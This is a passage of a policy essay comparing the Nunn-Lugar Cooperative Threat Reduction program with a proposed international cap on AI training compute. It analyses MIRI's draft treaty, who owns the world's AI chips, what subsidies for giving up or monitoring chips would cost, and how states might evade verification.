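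But Cato's warning was partly about the future, and the program did grow. Cato's argument became more plausible in the next decade, when Russia had more money. According to Dvorkin, Republicans in George W. Bush's first term said that Russia was investing heavily in its nuclear arsenal and could afford to destroy its old weapons alone.

#### Russia might have left the weapons alone

American money frees Russian money only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the same work, and it frees only the amount Russia would have spent. The argument that Russia would have made the cuts anyway therefore only partly supports the fungibility argument, because Russia might have retired a submarine and left it at the dock. In that case, paying to dismantle the submarine frees no Russian money.

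The submarine estimate gives an idea of the amount. If Russia would have dismantled 8 of the 18 submarines without help, at the average contract price of $5.8 million, the contracts released about $46 million:

8 submarines × $5.8 million ≈ $46 million over 45 months, or about $12 million a year

The actual figure was probably lower, because Russia had expected to cover much of the cost by selling scrap. The other $58 million or so would have paid for work that Russia was not going to do by the deadline.

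The store for nuclear material at Mayak is a more awkward case. In 1996 the Pentagon told Congress that it would pay no more than half the cost, or about $275 million. Russia was supposed to provide the rest, but GAO found in 1999 that Russia had budgeted only about $45 million, less than 14 percent of the two countries' total. After Russia said in April 1998 that it could not contribute significant funds in the future, the Pentagon agreed to pay up to $413 million, about 90 percent of the cost, for a store half the size.

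This could mean that Russia had no money, in which case the extra American payments freed no Russian money for other uses. But Russia may also have held back because it expected the Pentagon to make up the difference. Its officials did test how much the Americans would cover. In 1998 the Pentagon refused to pay about $76 million for items that included a garage, a car wash and a bus station. GAO attributes the shortfall to Russia's lack of funds, which is believable because it came a few months before the ruble collapsed. A recipient with more money could deliberately hold back its share.

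#### Equipment is harder to divert than cash

Supporters also pointed out that the Pentagon supplied goods and services instead of cash. This addresses the fear of theft but not the senators' worry about fungibility. Paying for finished work was better protection, provided Russia would not have done the work itself.

Even aid in kind might have gone straight to weapons makers in one area, helping defense companies move into civilian business, on which CTR planned to spend nearly $123 million. Of the four Russian enterprises it first chose, three were to remain state-owned, and the parent companies would go on making some military equipment. GAO warned that profits and technology from the new civilian firms could flow back to the parent companies. The Pentagon answered that without civilian work, managers would have every reason to keep their weapons production lines open. Both concerns were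 reasonable, but converting companies was a much weaker way to reduce a threat than cutting up a submarine. Congress later denied more money to the fund that invested in these companies.

#### Destroying an old launcher may be worth more than the money released

The United States could still come out ahead if some of its money was fungible. What it had to compare was:

value of the destruction the payment brings about > cost of the payment + harm done with the money it releases

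Perry called the program "defense by other means". Each SS-18 the United States paid to destroy could carry ten warheads, and the money this saved Russia would cover only part of the cost of a new missile. START I also limited the damage, because Russia could use the savings to modernize its arsenal but not to expand it beyond the treaty's limits.

Some supporters worried more about Soviet weapons being stolen or sold than about new Russian missiles. In the 1991 debate, which the Federation of American Scientists has reproduced, Senator Robert Byrd warned that the weapons could reach terrorists or unreliable governments through the black market. Moving warheads to secure sites would reduce that risk, even if Moscow spent the money it saved on its own forces.

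But this reply holds only if the payment caused the destruction. If Russia was going to destroy a missile at its own expense the following year, the payment only got it destroyed a year sooner, and Russia could spend the full amount it saved on other things. The reply is therefore convincing for the submarines of the late 1990s and much less so for the missiles of 2012.

Some members of Congress wanted to deal with fungibility by tying the aid to Russia's wider military and foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003) reports that the House debated such conditions at length for the fiscal year 1997 budget, but the final law did not include them. Opponents said Russia would refuse the aid, keep its nuclear weapons and continue the policies Washington disliked. They were probably right, given how little the 2002 freeze achieved.

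#### What spending data could settle

Russia's budget records could in principle show how much Russian money the aid freed for other uses. The most useful record would be Russia's yearly spending on eliminating each type of weapon from 1991 to 2018. If spending on dismantling submarines fell by several million dollars each time the Pentagon signed a contract to dismantle one, the aid was replacing Russian money. If Russia had been spending almost nothing before the contracts, the aid had little to replace.

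The end of the program in 2013 would provide a second test. Russia took over the costs of eliminations, so its spending on them should have risen. If its spending on new missiles fell at the same time, the earlier aid had probably been helping to pay for those missiles. But Russia's finances were changing for other reasons, including oil prices and the war in Ukraine, so even complete figures might leave some doubt.

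American auditors could not collect this data because they had no right to see how the defense ministry divided its budget. The surviving evidence is mostly testimony, such as the Russian official's recollection of having "absolutely no money" for eliminations. He is a credible witness to how bad things were, but he also ran the program that received the aid.

### What the formal evaluations found

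GAO came closest to formally evaluating the program's effect. In 1995 it looked for the program's "specific material impact", meaning the actual use of American aid to meet the program's goals. It found that the impact so far had been limited, although the aid had helped Ukraine return hundreds of warheads to Russia.

The Pentagon and the State Department objected that GAO had ignored the political effect of offering aid. GAO did not deny that effect, but said Congress had asked it about something else. It was more critical of the Pentagon's figures. The Pentagon had listed missiles with 2,825 warheads that had come off duty since the Soviet collapse, without showing how many had been removed with the help of American equipment. The Pentagon also said that Russia was "today" using American guillotine shears to cut up bombers, but Russia had not yet used the shears on any bombers.

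GAO asked for an account of how many weapons the aid had helped dismantle. Pentagon officials eventually said the number might be impossible to work out. GAO thought this number should at least be one of the main measures of the program, and it was right that without it, the Pentagon could take credit for anything Russia destroyed.

Other parts of the program were even harder to evaluate. CTR officials could count destroyed missiles, but GAO reported in 1996 that they lacked the data to judge independently how well Russia was controlling its nuclear materials. By then, they expected the whole program to cost $3.2 billion through 2001.

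None of these evaluations estimated how many weapons Russia would have destroyed without the money, or when. To estimate this, the Pentagon would have needed Russia's elimination schedule from before the first agreement in August 1993. It could have asked for the schedule when it asked Russia to justify each piece of equipment. Russia would have had reason to make the schedule look slow, but the Pentagon could have compared it with the 400 launchers that Russia was already eliminating on its own.

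## What an AI compute cap would ask states to give up, and who owns it

START I left its parties with surplus missiles to destroy. A compute cap could likewise leave countries with surplus AI chips to destroy, or it could let them keep their chips and restrict how they use them. The most detailed draft so far mainly restricts use.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their agreement would stop work on such AI until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would run the agreement, and other countries would join. The drafters concede that governments do not yet have the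 political will for this, and call their numbers guesses.

### Limits on training and on unmonitored chips

Companies create AI models by training them, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The draft sorts training by how many operations it uses:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training in writing, and can monitor it.
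- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- For further training of models that already exist, the upper limit is 10^23 FLOP.

Many developers had passed these limits before the draft came out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. They set the limits low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms get more out of the same computing power every year. The draft also restricts some AI research to slow these improvements in algorithms.

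Because inspectors cannot check how chips are used until they find them, the draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The number 16 depends on how long it would take to break the training limits in secret. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at low precision. If the chips run at half that rate:

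16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. A data center with 100,000 H100s could reach that level in less than three hours.

### Data centers, chip factories and countries outside

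Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips above the limit, bring it into declared facilities and register it. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, if inspectors could monitor them. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The drafters' timetable is slower than the one in their treaty text. They expect inspectors to start monitoring on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chip supplies it.) But they allow up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Universities and small companies own many of these clusters and would probably need the most help moving them.

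Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission.

Inspectors would also follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the United States and China could jointly limit how many the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine TSMC needs.

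Countries that stayed outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment for making them, but they could rent monitored chips over the internet. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to send its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or permanently disable them.

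### What the draft would pay for

None of the fifteen articles provides money for countries that give up chips or close factories. The only clause on sharing costs covers the coalition's regular budget, which comes from "assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council". At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, which would decide how to split the bill. Poorer members would not have to pay for the organization but would receive nothing toward their own costs.

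Scher and colleagues discuss compensation only in their commentary and an appendix, and only for a government's own citizens and companies. They note that the US government could take over chips under eminent domain, which requires it to pay the owners. In the appendix they suggest that governments could buy chips, or subsidize electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them.

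The appendix rates these programs as very useful for locating domestic clusters of around 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but gives them no role for clusters of 10,000 or more. It evidently treats compensation as a way to get small owners to come forward. It does not propose compensating Google for lost business or another country for its expenses.

The omission is a little surprising because the drafters looked hard for precedents. They cite START I repeatedly, but not the American money that helped carry it out. They mention the Nunn-Lugar program in a footnote, but only as the origin of a center that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. They cite the Montreal Protocol for how Congress changed American law to comply with it, not for its fund.

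The draft offers members access to chips rather than money. It also suggests pooling resources so that countries can benefit from AI without building their own programs. This could persuade a government that wants chips enough to accept inspectors. It would be less useful to a government that could not pay for the work, as Ukraine's could not in 1994.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so it is a related draft rather than an independent proposal. It sets the same limits on training and chips, but it has a council of 15 countries and a different budget, which all members fund on a scale derived from the United Nations' own. Poorer members would therefore owe something, though probably not much.

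Members could also make voluntary contributions to help other members with "capacity-building activities", including safe uses of AI. This is the closest that either draft comes to a compliance subsidy, but the articles on chips and factories don't provide for compensation.

### Five kinds of cost

The table separates the costs the MIRI draft would create. Where the draft does not assign a cost, the last column gives the party that would probably have to bear it.

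| Cost | When it would arise | What someone would spend or lose | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips | When inspectors cannot monitor a cluster where it is | Transport and space in another data center | The owner, unless the government helps |
| Monitoring chips | At every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Inspectors, cameras and changes to the building | The coalition for its own staff, probably the owner for the building |
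| Leaving chips idle | When inspectors cannot tell how people are using them | Income from the chips while they age | The owner |
| Destroying chips | When chips break or a country leaves | Whatever the chips are still worth | The owner |
| Closing or converting chip factories | When inspectors cannot monitor a factory, or the yearly limit cuts its output | Sales, and the cost of switching to other products | The chipmaker |

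For most of the weapons CTR eliminated, the main cost was the work of destroying them. Destroying a working AI chip should cost very little, and the main cost would be the owner's loss of something customers would pay to use. Leaving chips switched off for a long time could cost almost as much as destroying them, because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years.

It is hard to predict how many chips would have to sit idle. The draft allows people to keep running existing models. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, shows that most of the large owners are cloud companies with many customers. Epoch AI also says that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the companies building the most advanced models. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of their computing power to choose advertisements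 and recommend content. These uses could continue, although the companies might need an exemption to train new versions of their larger systems.

However, Scher and colleagues assumed that running existing models was fairly safe. As of August 2025, they did not think these models could obviously do much to help create superintelligence. They warned that monitoring could become harder or even impossible as models improved. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so an agreement signed now might require owners to switch off more chips than the drafters expected.

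The drafters also considered destroying all existing AI chips and dismantling the supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it. They decided this was not clearly worth losing the benefits of AI that people can use safely.

This choice largely determines what a subsidy would pay for. Under the draft, most owners would keep their chips, and the subsidy would mainly cover moving, monitoring and lost income. Under the stricter version, owners would lose their chips, as Ukraine lost its missiles, and the bill would be far larger.

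### Who owns the chips

In 1991 the surplus weapons belonged to governments that could barely pay their soldiers, whereas most AI chips now belong to some of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented chips and estimates a total of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

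The table compares these figures with a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The estimates for China overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Owner or user | Share of the world total | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Five US companies | 71% | Chips they own |
| Google alone | About 25% | Chips it owns, about 5 million H100-equivalents |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Chips they bought legally |
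| China, with smuggled chips | About 10% | Chips bought legally or smuggled in |
| China, with rented chips | About 14% | The same, plus chips rented abroad |
| Everyone else | About 24% | What remains after the five US companies and legal Chinese purchases |

The last row includes the American companies xAI and CoreWeave, so companies and governments in all other countries together own less than 24 percent.

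OpenAI and Anthropic do not have their own rows because they rent almost all the chips they use. OpenAI's data centers have computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, but the chips belong mainly to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. An agreement that paid only owners would give OpenAI nothing, even though the limit on training would hurt it more than most companies.

Figures by country are less reliable. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. Epoch AI's newer *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies rather than to the places where they are installed, and notes that American companies often build data centers abroad.

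Under a treaty, each government would be responsible for the chips on its own territory. If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia, Malaysia would have to declare it and let inspectors in, but the American company would lose the income if the chips were switched off. Malaysia would also be responsible for chips that a Chinese company rents there.

### Which parties could count as poorer

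China has by far the most chips of any country with a much lower average income than the United States, but its government can afford to move and monitor them without American help. In that respect, it is closer to the Russia of 2012, which no longer needed American money, than to the Russia of 1998. Under the MIRI draft, China would also help pay for the organization.

China's largest loss would probably be the chance to catch up. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by its chips' rated speed. The draft would ban or tightly control research on better chips, and China could not import more chipmaking equipment without American consent. Even if a subsidy covered a factory's lost sales, it would be unlikely to persuade a government that considers the factory essential to its security.

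Poorer countries that host foreign data centers have a better claim. They could lose jobs, tax revenue and electricity sales if the chips were switched off or moved, even though they do not own the chips. The Multilateral Fund's rules would not help them much, because they exclude foreign-owned shares.

Some of these governments may not know how many chips they have. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap Epoch AI included in its work on smuggling. A subsidy based on declared chips would first need a better count.

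Most poor countries have few AI chips. Their universities and small companies might need help moving a cluster into a monitored facility or paying for remote access to it. Their governments might also want something for giving up chips they had hoped to buy later. They would be in much the same position as the developing countries that had used few ozone-damaging chemicals by 1990 but still expected to need refrigerators.

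Limits on chip production would affect few other poor countries. The main effect would be on TSMC in Taiwan and its suppliers in other rich economies. The drafters hope Taiwan would follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the NPT.

### How the sums compare

Congress authorized $8.79 billion for CTR over 21 fiscal years. In 2026 alone, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investments, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). That was 77 percent more than the year before. The total is probably higher now, because in July Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

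At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend CTR's whole authorization in less than four and a half days:

$725 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $2 billion a day

$8.79 billion ÷ $2 billion ≈ 4.4 days

The comparison is rough because the companies' figure includes buildings and some equipment unrelated to AI, and because CTR's dollars were worth more in the 1990s. But even if adjusting for inflation doubled the CTR figure, it would cover only about nine days of the companies' spending.

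At the 2025 price of an H100, roughly $31,000, CTR's authorization would buy about 280,000 chips. That is 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, or a little over a quarter of what Chinese companies had bought legally. A program of CTR's size could not buy out the large American owners, and their own government would compensate them anyway. It could do much more in countries with only a few thousand chips, especially if it paid to move and monitor the chips instead of buying them.

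## How a subsidy for giving up AI chips could work and where it could fail

Researchers have published several plans for limiting AI chips by treaty, but none appears to specify what one state should pay another to give up its chips, or on what terms. The incentives in these plans are mostly help for small domestic chip owners or access to chips for countries that join. A subsidy between states would have to be modeled on the weapons cases, and any price given for it now is only illustrative.

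### Who would pay whom

A government could pay its own companies and universities to move their chips into large data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests offering startups and academic institutions tax incentives or help with infrastructure if they do so. Governments could also build shared computing centers and rent time on them cheaply, so that small users would not need their own chips. This is the closest of the proposals to compensation, but its purpose is to make chips easier to track.

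A government can fairly easily arrange to pay chip owners in its own country because it already has legal power over them. This doesn't help countries whose governments cannot afford the payments.

A payment from one state to another would look more like CTR. The two governments would need an umbrella agreement on tax, liability and inspection, and the payer would probably sign contracts directly with data centers, as the Pentagon did with the shipyards. But unlike the Soviet weapons, most chips are private property. If a local company owns them, its government would have to buy them or pass a law before promising them to anyone. The payer should therefore get the owner's signature as well as the government's, which the United States failed to do with the Russian missile fuel. If an American company owns the chips, a subsidy to the host country would not compensate the company, which would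 lose the most.

The payers could also set up a common fund, like the one under the Montreal Protocol. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a related "compute reserve" that several countries could run together. The reserve would buy chips, then resell them or lease out computing time at a pace its members chose. Countries would have a strong reason to join if it were the main or only source of advanced chips. But governments would have to put up a large sum at the start, and the reserve's purchases would probably raise the price of computing for everyone. The reserve also wouldn't remove existing chips, so it could slow the growth of computing power but not reduce the total.

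A treaty could also move money to poorer states by letting a state with fewer chips than its allowance sell the unused part to a richer one. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in allowances to reward efficiency in AI. Sales between states would raise money without a vote in any legislature, but the buyer would then use the computing power, and the world total could still rise to the cap.

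### What 10,000 chips would cost

Suppose a poorer state agrees to give up 10,000 H100-equivalents, all two years old and all owned by one local company. Scher and colleagues priced 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025:

$500,000 ÷ 16 = $31,250 per chip

10,000 × $31,250 = $312.5 million when new

If the chips last five years and lose value evenly, they lose $62.5 million a year:

$312.5 million − (2 × $62.5 million) = $187.5 million after two years

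The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. They would be worth $156.3 million with a four-year life and $208.3 million with a six-year life. Their market price could differ from both figures, especially if the cap made chips scarce.

The company would also lose the income from its chips, but a subsidy that covered both the chips' value and all of that income would pay for them twice, because a chip is worth money mainly for what it will earn. To recover $312.5 million over five years, the company has to earn at least $62.5 million a year after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. Over the chips' remaining three years, that comes to $187.5 million, which equals their depreciated value.

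The depreciated value leaves out profit. Suppose the chips earn $75 million a year after running costs, or a little under a dollar an hour each. The company would then lose an extra $12.5 million a year, or $37.5 million over three years. Even at $500 a chip for transport, shredding and inspectors to watch, physical destruction would add only $5 million. (The income and the $500 are both assumptions.) The total is:

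$187.5 million + $37.5 million + $5 million = $230 million

That is $23,000 a chip. The Pentagon could have dismantled about 40 submarines for the same total, at the average price of its first shipyard contracts. The 10,000 chips provide only about 0.05 percent of the world's AI computing power. Removing 1 percent at this price would cost $4.6 billion, a little over half of what Congress authorized for CTR in 21 years.

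The estimate leaves out interest, the empty building, the host government's lost taxes and any long-term electricity contract the company might have to keep paying after the chips are gone. Even if these costs are small, whoever bears them might be able to block the deal.

### Buying, destroying or monitoring the chips

Instead of destroying the chips, the payer could ship them to its own monitored data center or leave them where they are under inspection. The table compares the costs over three years, assuming that shipping costs the same as destruction and that monitoring costs $5 million to set up and $5 million a year to run.

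| Option | Compensation to the owner | Other costs | Total | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the chips and ship them out | $225 million | $5 million | $230 million | Working chips worth about $187.5 million |
| Pay to destroy them | $225 million | $5 million | $230 million | Certainty that nobody will use these chips again |
| Leave them running, with the owner losing a fifth of its income | $45 million | $20 million | $65 million | Inspectors on site |
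| Leave them switched off | $225 million | $20 million | $245 million | Inspectors on site, and chips that lose value unused |

Buying the chips looks like the cheapest option, because the payer could use or resell them and reduce its real cost to about $42.5 million. But unlike Russia's diluted uranium, a chip works just as well after it is sold. Unless the payer retires an equal amount of its own computing power, the purchase only moves chips from a poor country to a rich one. That would add to some governments' existing suspicion that the cap protects American and Chinese companies.

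On these assumptions, monitoring is cheaper than destruction unless the restrictions cost the owner more than about 93 percent of its income. Monitoring may also become cheaper over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it might take two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring that could withstand tampering by a capable state. They also think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years, provided someone was already tracking those chips.

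However, monitored chips remain usable if the agreement breaks down. A government could expel the inspectors and start training a banned model the same day. Running at half speed, 10,000 H100s would exceed the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. Destroying the chips would prevent this, but not for as long as destroying missiles did. Russia could not easily rebuild a silo, but a chip owner could order replacements, and the destroyed chips would have been near the end of their working lives in three years anyway. Paying to destroy chips makes sense only if the recipient also accepts a lasting limit on replacing them.

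A payer that mostly trusts the host government should therefore prefer monitoring, because it costs less and lets people keep using the chips. Destruction is worth the extra $165 million mainly when the payer thinks the government might break the agreement.

### Testing the scheme against earlier failures

#### Chips sold or rented to someone else

Russia's Ministry of Defense sold its missile fuel to the space program, which would pay for it when the Pentagon would not. A chip owner could get an even better offer, since companies that cannot legally buy advanced chips may pay more than the normal price. The owner could also rent the chips out over the internet, without moving them, until the inspectors arrived.

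To guard against a sale, the payer could record every chip's serial number as soon as the two sides sign, and pay only after inspectors have watched the chips being shredded. Under the MIRI draft, each country would register the location, type and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters and update the list at least every 90 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. A payer would also need a way to detect illegal trade in chips, which only two of the proposals include.

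American law may soon help by providing for closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, lawmakers were negotiating at the end of November 2026 over whether to include this in that year's defense legislation.

Matching serial numbers doesn't prove that an owner has given up working chips. The Pentagon's auditors matched the numbers on Russian fuel containers for years without being able to check what was inside. A chip owner could move labels from working chips to broken ones and hand in the broken ones, so inspectors would have to switch on at least a sample and measure its performance. Inspections also can't recover chips that the owner sold before the register existed.

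#### Money spent on newer chips

At the 2025 price, the $230 million from the example would buy 7,360 new H100s. If newer chips gave twice the computing power per dollar, the same money would buy the equivalent of 14,720 H100s, almost 50% more than the state had given up. The company could treat the subsidy as a trade-in and order better equipment without misusing the money.

The obvious protection is a limit on each country's total computing power, counted in H100-equivalents so that more powerful chips use up more of the limit. START I's overall limits gave the United States similar protection. The payer could also spread its payments over several years and stop them if the recipient exceeded the limit.

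A limit on chips would still let the recipient spend the money on power stations, chip research or computing time rented in a country outside the agreement. Some of this spending would be harmless, but some would prepare the recipient to expand quickly if the cap ended. Aid in kind would only partly solve the problem, as it did for CTR.

#### Chips bought in order to be paid for

If the program paid more than the market price, states could profit by buying chips to hand over. Suppose it paid $23,000 for every chip while similar used chips cost $15,000 elsewhere. A state that imported 10,000 of them and handed them over would make $80 million. The Kyoto climate treaty's credits for burning waste gas created a similar incentive.

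Like the Multilateral Fund, a chip program could set a cut-off date and pay only for chips that were already in the country when negotiations began. Manufacturers' sales records would help show when a chip arrived. The payer could also ask owners to prove what they had spent on the chips, and pay either that amount or the market value, whichever was lower.

Cut-off dates work best when nobody expects them. Governments would probably discuss a compute cap for years before signing one, and a country that expected a cap could stock up on chips early. The payers could choose an earlier date, but they would need reliable records from that year, which some governments probably lack, judging by the conflicting Malaysian and Chinese trade figures. Countries that had bought few chips by the cut-off date would also object that they were being punished for having been poor.

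#### Conditions that stop the work

Congress let disputes over human rights and biological weapons block payments for eliminating missiles and submarines. As many disputes could block a chip subsidy, because the recipients might buy Russian arms, censor the internet or vote against the payer at the United Nations.

Delay costs more with chips than it did with missiles. If new payments had stopped for 199 days, as they did for Russia in 2002, the 10,000 chips would have lost about $34 million of their value in the meantime:

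199 ÷ 365 × $62.5 million ≈ $34 million

The payer would overpay for chips that had aged during the delay if the price were fixed, but a price that fell as the chips aged would give the owner a reason to keep running them in the meantime and perhaps to look for another buyer.

Payers could reduce the risk of payments being cut off over unrelated disputes by depositing the full sum with a bank before work begins. The bank would release part of it each time inspectors confirmed a stage, and the only conditions would concern the chips. If donors pooled their money, several would have to agree before cutting off a recipient. But legislatures tend to dislike giving up this control, and Congress financed CTR one year at a time. Payers would also need to be able to stop payment if they found a hidden data center, and recipients would sometimes dispute the inspectors' findings.

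#### A recipient that grows rich and leaves

By 2012, Russia could afford to do without American money, and it refused the terms it had accepted when it was poor. A country that now has 10,000 chips could also become rich enough to refuse a subsidy's terms, perhaps because of AI.

Russia's departure from CTR did not restore the weapons the program had already destroyed. Shredded chips could not be restored either, but a country that left a chip program could replace them within months if anyone would sell to it. Monitoring is more fragile, because the payer's inspectors would leave while the country's remaining chips kept running. The duty to stay under the cap should therefore come from a treaty that continues after the payments end, as Russia's duties under New START did.

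The payers could also offer terms that a richer country would still accept, such as opening their own data centers to the same inspections and giving recipients a vote on how the fund spends its money. A repayment clause might discourage an early exit, though a government that had become rich enough to leave could probably afford to repay $230 million. If the country left, the cap would depend on chipmakers refusing to supply it. The United States and its allies could enforce this as long as they controlled the most advanced factories, but a Chinese company might sell if China was no longer cooperating.

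### The chips that nobody declares

A state could also hide some of its chips. Counting was easier with START I, because silos do not move and each side had watched the other's for decades. Suppose that a country has 100 chips, declares 95 and agrees to keep only 10. It destroys 85 in front of inspectors and has 15 left, half as many again as the agreement intended. The same 5 hidden chips matter more as the cut gets deeper:

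| Chips the country may keep, out of 100 | Chips it really has if it hides 5 | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 20 | 25 | 25% |
| 10 | 15 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% |

An error of 5 percent would be small compared with the uncertainty in current estimates. ChinaTalk's highest estimate of China's computing power is more than two and a half times its lowest. Governments could narrow this range with sales records and intelligence, but each would have reason to distrust figures from the other side's companies.

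The number of hidden chips can matter more than the percentage hidden. In the example of the poorer state, hiding 5 percent would mean keeping 500 H100s, which at half their peak speed could perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI to about a third each year. If that continued despite the draft's restrictions on research, after a year 500 chips could do work that had previously needed 1,500.

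Paying for each chip gives owners some reason to declare all of them. At $23,000 a chip, a company that hid 500 would forgo $11.5 million in payments. That would probably persuade a business that only wanted to make money, but it would hardly matter to a government set on training in secret.

When dealing with a government, payers would have to rely on detection. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect that those with fewer than 100 would be quite hard to find. A stock of 10,000 chips is therefore about the smallest that outsiders could count for themselves, and they might miss most of it if a state split the chips among a hundred sites.

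The draft would add surprise inspections and would protect and reward whistleblowers. A reward could be more effective than the subsidy itself, because installing and running a cluster takes many people and only one of them has to report it. But they might stay silent if they are soldiers or fear for their families. A few hidden chips matter least while the cuts are shallow, so the payers could start with shallow cuts and agree to deeper ones only after inspections had confirmed the chip count.

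### Paying with computing time

Most published plans that offer countries anything for joining, including the MIRI draft, offer access to chips. Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that once such an agreement existed, countries would join to keep their supply of advanced chips, even if they had not liked the idea at first.

For a poorer state, the subsidy could be computing time on chips in someone else's monitored data center instead of cash. A university that gives up its own cluster mainly wants to continue its research, and it could do so remotely. Unlike cash, the computing time could not be used to buy missiles, and the data center's operator could check for banned training. The recipient would also have a reason to comply every year because the benefit would arrive gradually.

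Paying in computing time might not be cheap. To replace the 10,000 chips for three years, the payer would have to set aside computing power that could otherwise earn about $225 million after running costs. The cost would be lower only if the payer used spare capacity. The company in the example was renting out its chips for profit, so computing time would compensate it only if it could resell that time. But if resale were allowed, some recipients would sell to companies that the payer was trying to keep out, and checking every customer's work would require looking at private data.

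The greater problem is dependence, because a government that rents chips can lose access overnight in a quarrel with Washington, whereas it could have kept its own chips running. This would repeat what happened to Belarus, but with more harm to the recipient, because hospitals and ministries might by then rely on the service. A recipient could ask for the computers to be kept in a neutral country or for several suppliers to share the commitment, which would protect it from one supplier but not from all of them acting together.

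American policy in late 2026 made such a promise harder to believe. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The government saw itself as closing a loophole in its export controls, but any country considering trading its chips for rented ones could see how quickly the rules might change.

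Belfield also expects complaints about fairness. Under the NPT, five states may keep nuclear weapons and all others are expected to go without them, and a chip agreement could create a similar division. He thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might resent limits on their access. Neither is poor, so a subsidy probably wouldn't change their minds.

Paying with computing time therefore seems best suited to universities, hospitals and governments that want to use AI but not sell computing. Companies that rent out chips would need to be paid in money.

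### Where US-China talks stand

The United States and China would both have to agree to a cap, and as of early December 2026 their reported talks were about accidents and military use, not limits on chips. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described the talks and the channel in similar terms.

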